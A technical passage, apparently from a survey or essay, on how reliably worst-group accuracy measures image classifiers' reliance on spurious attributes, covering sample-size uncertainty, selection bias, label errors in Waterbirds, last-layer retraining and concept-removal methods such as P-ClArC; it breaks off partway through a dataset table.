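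How much a paired test helps depends on how similar the two models' errors are. If exactly one model is right on a share $D$ of the images, detecting a difference $d$ takes about $D(1.96+0.84)^2/d^2$ images. If the errors are unrelated, $D$ is about 21%, and detecting a 2-point difference again takes about 4,100 images. If $D$ is 8%, it takes about 1,600, and 180 images are enough to detect a difference of roughly 6 points.

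But even this test can't find a significant difference of less than 3.3 points between two models on 180 images. A split of 5 to 0 has a p-value of 6%, so one model must classify at least six more images correctly than the other. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, the six best methods on CelebA have mean worst-group accuracies between 89.3% and 91.0%. If blond men are the worst group, that range is equivalent to about three images.

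McNemar's test requires each model's prediction for every image, not just its accuracy. It also compares accuracy on a single group. When the two models have different worst groups, researchers can use a bootstrap instead. They draw test images with replacement within each group, recalculate both models' worst-group accuracies, and repeat this many times to see how much the difference varies.

### Why the lowest score tends to be too low

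Suppose a model is equally accurate on four groups, and each measured accuracy has the same standard error. Some groups will score above the true accuracy by chance and others below it. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four scores, so on average it underestimates the true accuracy. If the errors are normally distributed, the average shortfall is 1.03 standard errors. With a true accuracy of 88% and 180 images per group, the expected worst-group accuracy is about 85.5%.

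The shortfall grows with the number of groups, to about 1.5 standard errors for 10 groups and 2.3 for 64. A model could be equally accurate on all 64 groups and still have an expected worst-group accuracy of about 82%.

In CelebA the other three groups are much larger than the group of blond men, so their scores vary less. If the true accuracy were 90% on all four groups, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 1.1 points too low on average.

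The bias almost disappears when one group is far less accurate than the rest, because that group then has the lowest score in nearly every sample. ERM models often have such a group. A correction that makes the groups equally accurate increases the bias, so the measured gain in worst-group accuracy tends to understate the true gain.

One way to avoid the bias is to identify the worst group on validation data and report that group's accuracy on the test set. This gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen group, although another group's true accuracy may be lower.

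### Why the best validation score tends to be too high

Choosing the model with the highest validation score tends to overstate its accuracy. If 50 models all had a true accuracy of 88% on waterbirds on land, and their validation scores on 133 images had independent errors, the highest score would average about 94%. Testing the models on the same images reduces this effect, because an unusually hard set of images lowers all the scores together. If exactly one of any two models is right on 8% of the images, the highest score averages about 92%.

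Noise also leads to worse model selection. Suppose the candidate models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the model with the highest validation score would score 6.0 points above the candidates' mean, but its true accuracy would be only 3.4 points above the mean. The model with the highest true accuracy would be 4.5 points above the mean.

There can be many more candidate models than hyperparameter combinations. For Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues chose among 50 combinations and 360 stopping points, one after each pass through the data. That makes 18,000 candidates, though models from neighbouring passes are very similar.

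The Waterbirds dataset card on Hugging Face warns that tuning by worst-group accuracy would probably be noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training set. With the training set's proportions, only about 14 of the 1,199 validation images would show waterbirds on land. At 88% accuracy, the standard error for that group would be 8.7 points instead of 2.8.

A separate test set gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen model's accuracy, as long as nobody used the test results to choose it. This condition can fail gradually when many researchers use the same benchmark, because they are more likely to publish and build on methods that do well on its test images.

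In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) suspect that this has happened with Waterbirds. They trained and tested an ERM model on images with the backgrounds removed to estimate what a model could achieve without the spurious attribute. Its worst-group accuracy was 85.6%, but several correction methods scored higher on the ordinary images, including Group DRO (87.2%) and last-layer retraining (89.7%).

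This is weak evidence of overfitting to the benchmark. Removing the backgrounds does not balance the classes, so the reference model may have predicted "waterbird" too rarely. Group DRO and last-layer retraining, by contrast, also counteract that imbalance. Kirichenko and colleagues' network for birds on plain grey reached 95.5%, well above the supposed ceiling.

### What "± standard deviation over seeds" leaves out

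Papers often report a mean and standard deviation over several training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine random choices such as the order of the training images. We can write the score of run $r$ as

$$a_r=A+T+S_r,$$

where $A$ is the average accuracy over all possible runs and test images, $T$ is the error due to the particular test images, and $S_r$ is the effect of the particular run. All runs use the same test images, so $T$ raises or lowers every score by the same amount. The standard deviation over seeds therefore measures only the variation in $S_r$.

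If $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_S$ are the standard deviations of the two errors, the mean over $k$ runs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{k}}.$$

More runs reduce only the second term. The next table compares the standard deviations that Idrissi and colleagues report over five runs with the binomial standard error for the test images, assuming the worst group has 180 images in CelebA and 642 in Waterbirds.

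| Dataset | Method | Worst-group accuracy | Standard deviation over runs, points | Standard error from test images, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ERM | 79.7% | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| CelebA | Just Train Twice | 75.6% | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 86.9% | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Waterbirds | ERM | 85.5% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Waterbirds | Just Train Twice | 85.6% | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 87.1% | 3.4 | 1.3 |

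(The binomial figure is slightly too large for a mean over runs, because some errors on individual images differ between runs and partly average out.)

The reported worst-group accuracy of Just Train Twice on Waterbirds is 85.6 ± 0.2, but the uncertainty from the test images is seven times as large as that 0.2. On CelebA, the method's results vary so much between runs that, for a single model, training is a larger source of uncertainty than the test images.

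The deviation over seeds covers only part of the randomness in training. Idrissi and colleagues explain that theirs reflects the shuffling and subsampling of the data and the random starting values of the last layer. Because the networks started from pretrained weights, it doesn't measure how much a different pretraining run would change the result. It also leaves out the randomness of the hyperparameter search, since another 50 random combinations might have included a better one.

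A standard deviation estimated from few runs is itself uncertain. The paper on hierarchical ambiguity sets reports 90.6 ± 0.2 for Group DRO on Waterbirds, based on three runs. If the scores are normally distributed, that 0.2 is compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3 points.

Significance tests across seeds have the same limitation. Idrissi and colleagues tested whether the methods' mean accuracies were equal, separately for methods with and without group labels in training. They found differences only on CivilComments, where class subsampling was worse, and on MultiNLI, where Group DRO was better. These tests account only for variation between runs, so they don't show whether a difference would persist on new test examples. A bootstrap can account for both sources of error by resampling the training runs as well as the test examples.

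### Label errors in the smallest group

A larger test set reduces sampling error but does not correct wrong labels. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) tested a correction that hides the parts of an image a model relies on most. They found that some landbirds in Waterbirds were labeled as waterbirds and that some of the background photographs already contained birds. They fixed the labels and removed the images with extra birds.

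The three mislabelled species are the Western Wood-Pewee, the Eastern Towhee and the Western Meadowlark, according to the paper on hierarchical ambiguity sets. The error probably came from an automatic search of the species names for "tern", a seabird, because both "Western" and "Eastern" contain those letters. A species table in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still marks the Eastern Towhee as a waterbird.

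Three mislabeled species can make a large difference. The bird collection behind Waterbirds has 200 species, and the test set has 5,794 images, or about 29 per species, so the three species should account for about 87 test images, half of them on land. That half is almost 7% of the 642 test images labeled as waterbirds on land. A model that recognized every bird correctly would score only about 93% on this group, because its correct answers on the mislabeled images would be counted as errors.

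Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% for ERM on the corrected dataset and compare it with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues had published. Most of that difference probably has causes other than the correction, since Idrissi and colleagues reached 85.5% with ERM through tuning and model selection.

The paper on hierarchical ambiguity sets has a better comparison, in which Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with the original labels and 94.1% with the corrected ones. This 3.5-point difference is larger than the spread among the paper's five methods that use group labels, which scored between 89.2% and 90.8% on the original dataset.

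The wrong labels also made the paper's harder version of Waterbirds look easier than the original. In the harder version, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in the test. Group DRO scored 91.7% on it, more than on the original. But the harder version had corrected labels, and Group DRO did better on the original once its labels were corrected too.

Label errors are especially harmful to accuracy estimates for small groups, because a few mislabelled examples from a large group can make up much of a small one. The CelebA test set has 7,535 non-blond men. If annotators had wrongly marked just 0.5% of them as blond, about 38 of the 180 men labelled blond, or 21%, would be mislabelled. The same mistakes would hardly change the accuracy on non-blond men.

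Some annotation errors don't affect worst-group accuracy. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) cites an error rate of about 4% for the species labels in the bird collection, but mistaking one gull for another, for example, leaves the waterbird label correct. Errors that do affect the tested labels can reverse a comparison between models. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* describes a case in which the image network NASNet appears more accurate than ResNet-18 with the original labels but is less accurate with corrected ones.

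### Borrowing strength from other groups

*Disaggregated evaluation*, which measures a model's performance separately for each group, has methods for small samples. One of them, *SureMap* (2024), starts from two simple estimates of a group's accuracy. The accuracy measured on that group alone is unbiased but unreliable when the group is small. The overall accuracy is more stable, but it gives every group the same estimate.

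A compromise is to take a weighted mean of the two, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. In a simple version, the estimate for group $g$ is

$$\tilde A_g=w_gA_g+(1-w_g)\bar A,\qquad w_g=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_g^2},$$

where $\bar A$ is the mean accuracy across groups, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the groups' true accuracies, and $\sigma_g$ is the standard error of the group's measured accuracy. Suppose a group scores 75%, the mean is 92% and $\tau$ is 6 points. With 180 images in the group, the estimate is 78.8%. With 20 images, it is 87.3%, because the group's own score is much less reliable.

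*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) compares several methods of this kind, including a regression that predicts each group's performance from the attributes that define it. It also tests James-Stein and empirical Bayes estimators, which shrink the group scores by an amount estimated from the data. All three methods were substantially more accurate than separate group averages.

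However, when researchers test for spurious correlations, shrinkage can hide the failure they are looking for. A model that uses gender to recognize blond hair should do unusually badly on blond men, so researchers have reason to expect this group to differ from the others. With only 20 blond men, the shrinkage in the example above would raise a measured accuracy of 75% to 87.3%.

A regression on label and attribute can introduce the same error. Suppose accuracy is 95% on non-blond women, 99% on non-blond men and 85% on blond women. If hair colour and gender had separate, additive effects, accuracy on blond men would be $99+85-95=89\%$. But relying on gender raises accuracy when hair colour and gender fit the correlation and lowers it when they don't. This is an *interaction* between hair colour and gender, so shrinking the interaction towards zero would hide evidence of a shortcut.

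It may be safer to borrow strength selectively. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) does this for school tests, where small samples prevent some student groups' results from being reported. Its regression estimates separately how much each coefficient varies between areas, such as states, and borrows more for coefficients that vary less. A comparable analysis of classifiers could treat models or datasets as the areas and allow the interaction to vary freely, but it would need results from many models or datasets to estimate that variation.

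## Can a model keep using the spurious attribute while worst-group accuracy rises?

A model can keep using the background as much as before even when its worst-group accuracy rises by far more than chance would explain. The rise has at least five possible causes. The decision threshold may have moved, the network may recognize the core feature better, or its last layer may combine the same features differently. The model may also use a shortcut that the group labels don't cover, or the minority examples in the test set may be so alike that it can learn them as a special case.

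### Better recognition of the core feature

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* derives a formula that splits worst-group error into a spurious term and a core term. It applies to a linear classifier on top of a network's features. Let $S$ be the distance between the mean scores of the same kind of bird on the two backgrounds, and let $C$ be the distance between the mean scores of the two kinds of bird on the same background. Both are in standard deviations of the score. If the background hurts the minority groups, as it usually does under ERM, the worst-group error is

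$$E=\Phi\!\left(\frac{S-C}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bird moves the average score $C/2$ to the correct side of the threshold, and a misleading background moves it $S/2$ back. (The formula is exact if the scores in every group are normal with the same standard deviation and the threshold lies halfway between the classes.)

A larger core term is enough for a low error, because the error depends only on the difference between the core and spurious terms. The paper instead concludes that a low error requires both a larger core term and a smaller spurious term. The table shows three ways to improve a model, assuming the background shifts every score by the same amount.

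| Model | $C$ | $S$ | Worst-group accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2 | 69.1% | 30.2% |
| Ignores the background | 3 | 0 | 93.3% | 0% |
| Gets stronger evidence from the bird | 5 | 2 | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Has half as much noise in its scores | 6 | 4 | 84.1% | 15.9% |

The second and third models have the same worst-group accuracy, but in the third the background still shifts every score as far as it did originally. The flip rate falls only because fewer birds are close to the threshold. Halving the noise doubles the background's effect relative to the noise, yet worst-group accuracy rises by 15 points.

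The paper's correction lowers the spurious term and raises the core term at the same time. With this correction, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 91.2%, versus 69.1% for ERM, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from each change.

Networks differ widely in how well they recognize the core feature. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compares ERM with several corrections, then tests 78 combinations of architecture and pretraining on Waterbirds. A standard ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% with ERM and 90.6% with Group DRO, a well-known correction. In the second experiment, ConvNeXt Large, a bigger network pretrained on far more images, reached 88.9% with ERM alone. A better network can therefore produce most of the gain from Group DRO without any step aimed at the background.

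To measure the quality of each network's features separately from the weights its last layer gives them, Izmailov and colleagues retrained that layer on group-balanced images and recorded the new worst-group accuracy. A ResNet-50 whose features had never been trained on Waterbirds scored 88.2%, and training them on Waterbirds raised this only to 92.9%. One version of ConvNeXt Large scored 94% before this training and 94.3% after. Many of the Waterbirds species types were already classes in its pretraining data. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main test of whether a method learns better features, especially with large-scale pretraining.

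Across architectures, networks with higher average accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining. The relationship was close to linear on three of the four image datasets and was the same for convolutional networks and vision transformers.

Better features may not explain every gain. Group DRO led ERM by almost 22 points on Waterbirds before last-layer retraining, but afterward ERM scored 91.1% and Group DRO 90.0%. After retraining, no correction beat ERM by more than 1 or 2 points on any dataset. Group DRO seems to have given existing features better weights instead of learning the bird better. Its gain could therefore reflect a lower weight on the background, although retraining the last layer also moves the decision threshold.

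Regularization had a similar effect. On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay had worst-group accuracy about 5 points lower than networks trained with the best setting, but they had the highest worst-group accuracy after the last layer was retrained.

### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting, the method of Kirichenko and colleagues, uses the same procedure to correct the model. The balanced dataset comes from half of the validation set and contains all images of the smallest group and an equal number of randomly chosen images from each other group. The new last layer is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and the researchers use the other half of the validation set to choose the strength of the penalty. They repeat the image selection and the fitting ten times and average the weights.

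Suppose $z_j(c,a)$ is the value of feature $j$ for bird $c$ on background $a$, and $w_j$ is its weight. Changing the background to $a'$ changes the score by

$$\sum_j w_j\,[\,z_j(c,a')-z_j(c,a)\,].$$

Retraining changes the weights but not the features' response to the background. Reliance ends only if the weighted changes cancel for every bird.

Training on balanced data doesn't guarantee that a model stops using the spurious attribute. Let the bird type $y$ and the background $a$ each be $1$ or $-1$, with no correlation between them. One feature measures $y+a$ plus some noise, and another measures $a$ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting the second feature from the first would cancel the background but add all of the second feature's noise, so the least-squares solution subtracts only 0.8 times the second feature. The score then depends on $y+0.2a$, which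 keeps a fifth of the background's effect on the first feature even though the background carries no information about the bird type.

In an experiment from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, a group-balanced set did not seem necessary for raising worst-group accuracy. The researchers randomly split the training data, trained a network on one part, and retrained its last layer on the other, sampling the classes equally. Worst-group accuracy was up to 17 points higher than for class-balanced ERM on all the data. They called this result surprising and unexplained, because both parts had the same group imbalance.

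In the paper's main comparison, the retraining data came from the validation set:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Last layer retrained, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Last layer retrained, groups balanced | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Balancing the classes can also bring the groups closer to balance. In the Waterbirds validation set, each class is split evenly between the backgrounds, so balancing the classes makes the groups equal. In CivilComments, the four groups make up 55%, 34%, 7% and 5% of the training data, and balancing the classes changes these shares to 31%, 19%, 29% and 21%. In CelebA, however, blond men would still make up only about 3% of the data, and group balancing was 13 points better than class balancing.

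*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* re-examined the unexplained gain two years later. The researchers first suspected *neural collapse*, in which the features of all training examples in a class shrink towards the class mean. If this happened, the majority group would dominate that mean, while held-out examples would stay varied. But they found no collapse within the usual length of training.

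Group balance explained the results better. Retraining greatly improved on ERM when the held-out data had better group balance than the training data, but not when the balance was the same. When the original training had balanced the classes badly, retraining could also raise worst-group accuracy to that of a model trained with good class balancing. Some of the 17 points may therefore reflect a weak baseline, since class-balanced ERM can overfit badly in long training.

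Class balancing alone leaves the correlation between background and class in place, so relying on the background still helps the new last layer predict the class.

Another variant, automatic feature reweighting, changes the balance within classes without group labels. It weights each held-out example by $e^{-\gamma p}$, where $p$ is the ERM model's probability for the correct label and $\gamma$ is a tunable constant. It also corrects for class size. With $\gamma=4$, an image with $p=0.1$ counts about 25 times as much as one with $p=0.9$. Images that contradict the correlation gain weight if the ERM model tends to get them wrong.

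### What retraining did to reliance

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied deep feature reweighting to Waterbirds and to ISIC Skin, a set of photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign photographs show a coloured patch on the skin, but none of the malignant ones do. The researchers pasted patches onto malignant images to create the missing group for validation and testing.

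The next table adds the range of flip rates consistent with each pair of accuracies. The range runs from the difference between the two error rates to their sum. The first accuracy in each pair is for images on land or without a patch.

| Images | ERM, accuracies | ERM, flip rate | Retrained, accuracies | Retrained, flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 99.6%, 86.5% | 13–14% | 95.6%, 91.3% | 4–13% |
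| Waterbirds | 72.9%, 96.5% | 24–31% | 92.6%, 95.1% | 3–12% |
| Malignant lesions | 64.4%, 65.0% | 1–71% | 85.8%, 98.6% | 13–16% |
| Benign lesions | 94.3%, 100% | 6% | 77.7%, 95.8% | 18–27% |

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.9% to 91.3%. Reliance on the spurious attribute fell too, with the flip rate for waterbirds dropping from at least 24% to at most 12%.

On ISIC Skin, worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 77.7%, but the flip rate for benign lesions at least tripled, if benign images with and without patches are otherwise alike. That assumption is less safe than for Waterbirds, because the images with and without patches are different photographs and may differ in more than the patch. Le and colleagues report 85.8% rather than 77.7% because they follow the group that was worst under ERM, but benign lesions without a patch had since become the worst group.

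The retrained classifier was also more accurate on patched images of both classes, which it could not have achieved just by treating a patch as a sign of a benign lesion. This may be because the patches on malignant images were pasted and those on benign images were real. The retraining data contained both kinds, so the last layer could have learned to tell them apart.

Le and colleagues also looked at activation maps, which highlight the image regions that contribute to a prediction. On ISIC Skin, retraining had set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, including those of neurons that responded only to patches. But it kept some neurons that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and switched to the patch when there was one. The maps shown are selected examples, and the researchers caution that such maps can be inaccurate.

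*Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) traces these mixed features to a common step in image networks. Each *channel* of a convolutional network records how strongly some pattern appears at each place in the image, and the network averages each channel over all places before the last layer. If a core feature on the left and a spurious one on the right activate the same channel, the average mixes them. Retraining the last layer can then only raise or lower the weight of the mixture.

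Their correction learns which places to emphasize before averaging. They trained this step together with a new last layer on a small balanced dataset. They tested it on images that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of an object. The object defines the label, and the digit matches the label in 95% of the training images.

They also measured reliance directly. They replaced the object with one from another image and recorded the change in the output, $E_{\text{core}}$, and then did the same with the digit to get $E_{\text{spu}}$. The *core effect percentage* is the average of

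$$\frac{E_{\text{core}}}{E_{\text{core}}+E_{\text{spu}}}\times100\%.$$

| Method | Core effect percentage | Minority-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.9% | 67.5% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 81.6% | 75.6% |
| Deep attention reweighting | 95.2% | 79.0% |

Minority-group accuracy here means accuracy on bias-conflicting examples. For comparison, a network trained without the correlation had a core effect percentage of 95.6%.

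Both measures improved with each method, but not in proportion. Deep feature reweighting achieved 70% of the newer method's gain in accuracy but 46% of its reduction in the digit's share of the effect. Accuracy was 3.4 points higher with the newer method than with deep feature reweighting (79.0% against 75.6%), while the digit's share was 4.8% rather than 18.4%.

The core effect percentage is a ratio, so a larger core effect can raise it too. If the object's effect roughly doubled and the digit's effect stayed the same, the percentage would rise from 70% to about 82%, which is the result for deep feature reweighting. The object's effect would have to grow more than eightfold to explain the newer method's result this way, so that result is much stronger evidence that the digit's effect shrank.

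Two further tests support the explanation. When Chew and Wang also retrained the last convolutional layer, which gave the network more adjustable weights than the new method does, the core effect percentage was still only 85.7%. On coloured digits, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels, choosing places gave no clear advantage.

The last layer may also lack core features that earlier layers had. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, selected features from all layers and retrained a classifier on them, which raised worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. The gain could come from recovering core features as well as avoiding spurious ones.

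### Shortcuts that the groups do not record

Group accuracies are designed to reveal only the shortcut that defines the groups. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to see what happens when there are two shortcuts. The task is to distinguish urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The shortcuts are the scene behind the car, such as an alley or a forest road, and another object on the right of the image, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

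In training, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of the images, only the background in 4.75%, only the object in 4.75%, and neither in 0.25%. In the test set, all eight combinations of car, background and object are equally common.

Li and colleagues compare accuracy on the uncommon combinations with the adjusted average accuracy, which they call in-distribution accuracy. The background gap is the difference between the two when only the background is uncommon, and the object gap is the difference when only the object is uncommon. The last column is for images in which both are uncommon.

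| Method | Attribute labels used | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Gap for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None in training | 97.8% | −14.6 | −11.3 | −68.5 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group subsampling | Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Deep feature reweighting | Background | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Group subsampling | Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
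| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

Suppose an evaluator had recorded only the background. The published gaps imply that ERM would be right on 56% of cars with an uncommon background and 93% of those with a common one. Group subsampling with background labels would be right on 75% of both. Worst-group accuracy would have risen by 19 points and the gap would have disappeared. But the model trained with group subsampling is right on only 56% to 57% of cars that appear with an uncommon object, whatever the background.

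The gaps that Li and colleagues report don't always establish their conclusion that reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on the other. When an ERM model classifies a car shown with an uncommon object, a matching background offsets some of the harm from the object. A correction that ends the use of the background also removes this help, so the object gap can grow even if the object affects the score no more than before.

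A simple model allows for this. Suppose that the score for the correct class is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $c\pm b\pm o$. The car contributes $c$, and the background and the object contribute $b$ and $o$, with a plus sign when they match the car. Fitting this model to the published accuracies gives the following effects:

| Method | Attribute labels used | Background effect $b$ | Object effect $o$ |
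|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None in training | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Group DRO | Background | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Group subsampling | Background | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Group subsampling | Object | 1.11 | 0.04 |

Group subsampling with background labels eliminated the background's effect and left the object's effect almost unchanged, even though the object gap more than tripled. With object labels, it increased the background's effect by about 40%. So subsampling sometimes makes a model rely more on the other shortcut and sometimes only reveals reliance that was already there.

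Inferring the groups from a model's errors doesn't solve the problem. After one pass through the data, ERM's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of the validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice had a larger object gap than ERM (13.3 points against 11.2) when it used the errors after one pass, and a larger background gap (23.3 against 15.3) when it used the errors after two.

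Some corrections reduced all three gaps. Li and colleagues' method swaps backgrounds and objects between the two types of car and trains a separate last layer for each kind of change. With this method, the gaps were 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both together.

The researchers also found an unrecorded shortcut in ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image lowered the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%. Because only the watermark changed, the drop directly measures the model's reliance on it.

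They then retrained the last layer on images with altered textures, which made the network slightly less dependent on texture but no less dependent on the watermark. The drop in accuracy on restyled images shrank from 69.4 to 64.0 points, while the drop from the watermark stayed about the same, at 25.9 points compared with 25.4.

### Minority examples that are too much alike

Worst-group accuracy averages over the minority examples in the test set. A network could use being male as evidence against blond hair and still correctly classify blond men who resemble those in its training set. If the blond men in the test set also resemble them, the network will score well on that group.

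*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* tested how much worst-group accuracy drops when the minority group changes between training and testing. In a modified version of CelebA, none of the blond men in the training set wore glasses, but all of those in the test set did. The table compares worst-group accuracy on the original and modified versions. LISA trains on blends of images, and PDE starts with a small group-balanced set and gradually adds more data.

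| Method | Original CelebA | Modified CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| PDE | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| LISA | 89.3% | 60.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| The paper's own method | 90.4% | 72.1% |

PDE had the highest score on the original dataset and lost 34.7 points on the modified version. Its results there had a standard deviation of 11.2 points over three runs, but Group DRO lost 29.5 points with much less variation. The adjusted average accuracy of both methods fell by less than half a point.

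Such a weakness could easily go unnoticed in an ordinary test set. If 9 of the 180 blond men wore glasses, and a model classified 56.3% of them and 91.0% of the others correctly, its accuracy on all 180 would be 89.3%. That is 1.7 points below its accuracy on the men without glasses, a difference smaller than the standard error for a group of that size.

But the experiment doesn't show that the models used gender. It changed the training data as well as the test data, so that every man with glasses in the training set had non-blond hair. The networks may have learned this new, perfect cue for "not blond". Group DRO could not discourage this, since its groups are defined by gender but not by glasses.

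A change in the minority group can also make the core feature harder to recognize. In another of the paper's tests, the researchers rotated the minority digits by 90 degrees, only at test time. Worst-group accuracy fell from 73.1% to 65.9% for group DRO and from 59.8% to 28.0% for last-layer retraining. Rotation makes a digit's shape less informative but doesn't change its colour, so colour may decide more of the predictions.

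The formula for worst-group error shows why we can't identify the cause of a fall in accuracy from the fall alone. Of the two models that scored 93.3%, one ignored the background and the other used it. If unfamiliar birds lower $C$ by 2 for both models, both fall to 69.1% on the minority group. They differ only on birds of the same kind that appear on the usual background, where the model that uses the background scores 99.4% and the other still scores 69.1%.

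A more informative version of the CelebA test would therefore split blond women the same way, training on those without glasses and testing on those with glasses. If accuracy fell about equally for women and men, the glasses would be the likelier cause. A much larger fall for men would suggest that gender was the cause.

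## What does the metric show after a concept has been removed from a network?

Retraining the last layer changes how much weight a network gives to its features. Other corrections edit the features themselves, for example by finding the part of the network's activations that represents the background and suppressing it. Suppressing a feature can also move the decision threshold or damage the core feature, and researchers often train the network further after the edit. Each of these changes can affect worst-group accuracy.

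### Projecting out a direction

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced *P-ClArC* (projective class artifact compensation). The method treats an attribute, such as a watermark, as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, which are the numbers the layer passes to the next one.

1. Record the activations of images from one class, some with the watermark and some without.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. Its weights, scaled to length 1, are the direction $v$.
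3. Take the mean activation of the images without the watermark as a reference point $m$.
4. Replace the activation $h$ of every new image with $h'=h-v\,(v\cdot(h-m))$.

All images then have the same position along $v$ as the reference point, so later layers can't use that direction to tell them apart. The basic method requires no further training.

Suppose the next step is a linear class score $w\cdot h+b$. The projection changes it by

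$$w\cdot h'-w\cdot h=-(w\cdot v)\,(v\cdot(h-m)).$$

If $\mu$ is the mean activation of the data, this change has two parts:

$$-(w\cdot v)\,(v\cdot(h-\mu))\;-\;(w\cdot v)\,(v\cdot(\mu-m)).$$

The first part differs between images and averages zero. It cancels the differences in score that came from $v$. The second part is the same for every image, so it acts like a moved threshold. It disappears only if the data's mean and the reference point have the same position along $v$, or if the score didn't use $v$ in the first place. (When several non-linear layers follow the projection, the formula is only an approximation.)

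The 2019 paper reported this shift in its toy example, where the corrected boundary was closer to one class. It suggested the mean of all images in the affected class as an alternative reference point, but kept the original so that the scores for images without the artifact would not change.

The shift can matter more for worst-group accuracy than the removal does. In the Gaussian example used earlier for thresholds, the score was $y+0.5a+\varepsilon$ and the model predicted the positive label above 0.5. Projecting out the attribute gives $a$ the same value for every example:

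| Value of $a$ after projection | Accuracy, positive examples | Accuracy, negative examples | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 99.9% | 84.1% |
| 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

The uncorrected model had a worst-group accuracy of 50%. All three projections end its reliance on the attribute, but the first leaves worst-group accuracy at 50%. Conversely, projecting out a direction unrelated to the attribute could add 0.5 to every score, which would raise worst-group accuracy to 84.1% without changing the attribute's effect.

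The estimated direction can also be wrong. Suppose one coordinate of the activations holds the core feature, the other holds the attribute, and the estimate is off by an angle $\theta$. The corrected weights are perpendicular to the estimated direction, so the attribute keeps a weight of $\tan\theta$ relative to the core feature. At 20 degrees, this is 0.36, compared with 0.5 in the example before correction. Depending on which way the estimate is off, the attribute's weight may also have the opposite sign from before.

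*Reactive Model Correction* (2024) found a strong overlap between artifact and class directions in a network trained on pictures of artificial birds. Suppressing the artifact pushed images across the decision boundary. The paper proposes applying the correction only under certain conditions, such as when the network predicts a particular class.

### Penalizing sensitivity to a direction

*From Hope to Safety* (2023) introduced *RR-ClArC*, where RR stands for "right reason". It leaves the activations in place and trains the later layers to ignore the direction, by adding a penalty to the ordinary classification loss:

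$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\bigl(\nabla_h\,g(h)\cdot v\bigr)^2.$$

Here $g(h)$ is a weighted sum of the class scores, and the term in brackets is its slope along $v$. For a linear score, the penalty is $(w\cdot v)^2$, so a strong penalty drives $w\cdot v$ towards zero. The method has no reference point, so it has no built-in shift, but the training can still move the threshold. In a non-linear network, a large change along $v$ can still alter the output even if the slope is small at the training images.

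### Delzer and Bender's comparison

Delzer and Bender tested both methods when examples that contradict the correlation are extremely scarce. They used five image datasets:

| Dataset | What defines the label | Spurious attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling (CelebA) | Smile | Opacity of an added watermark |
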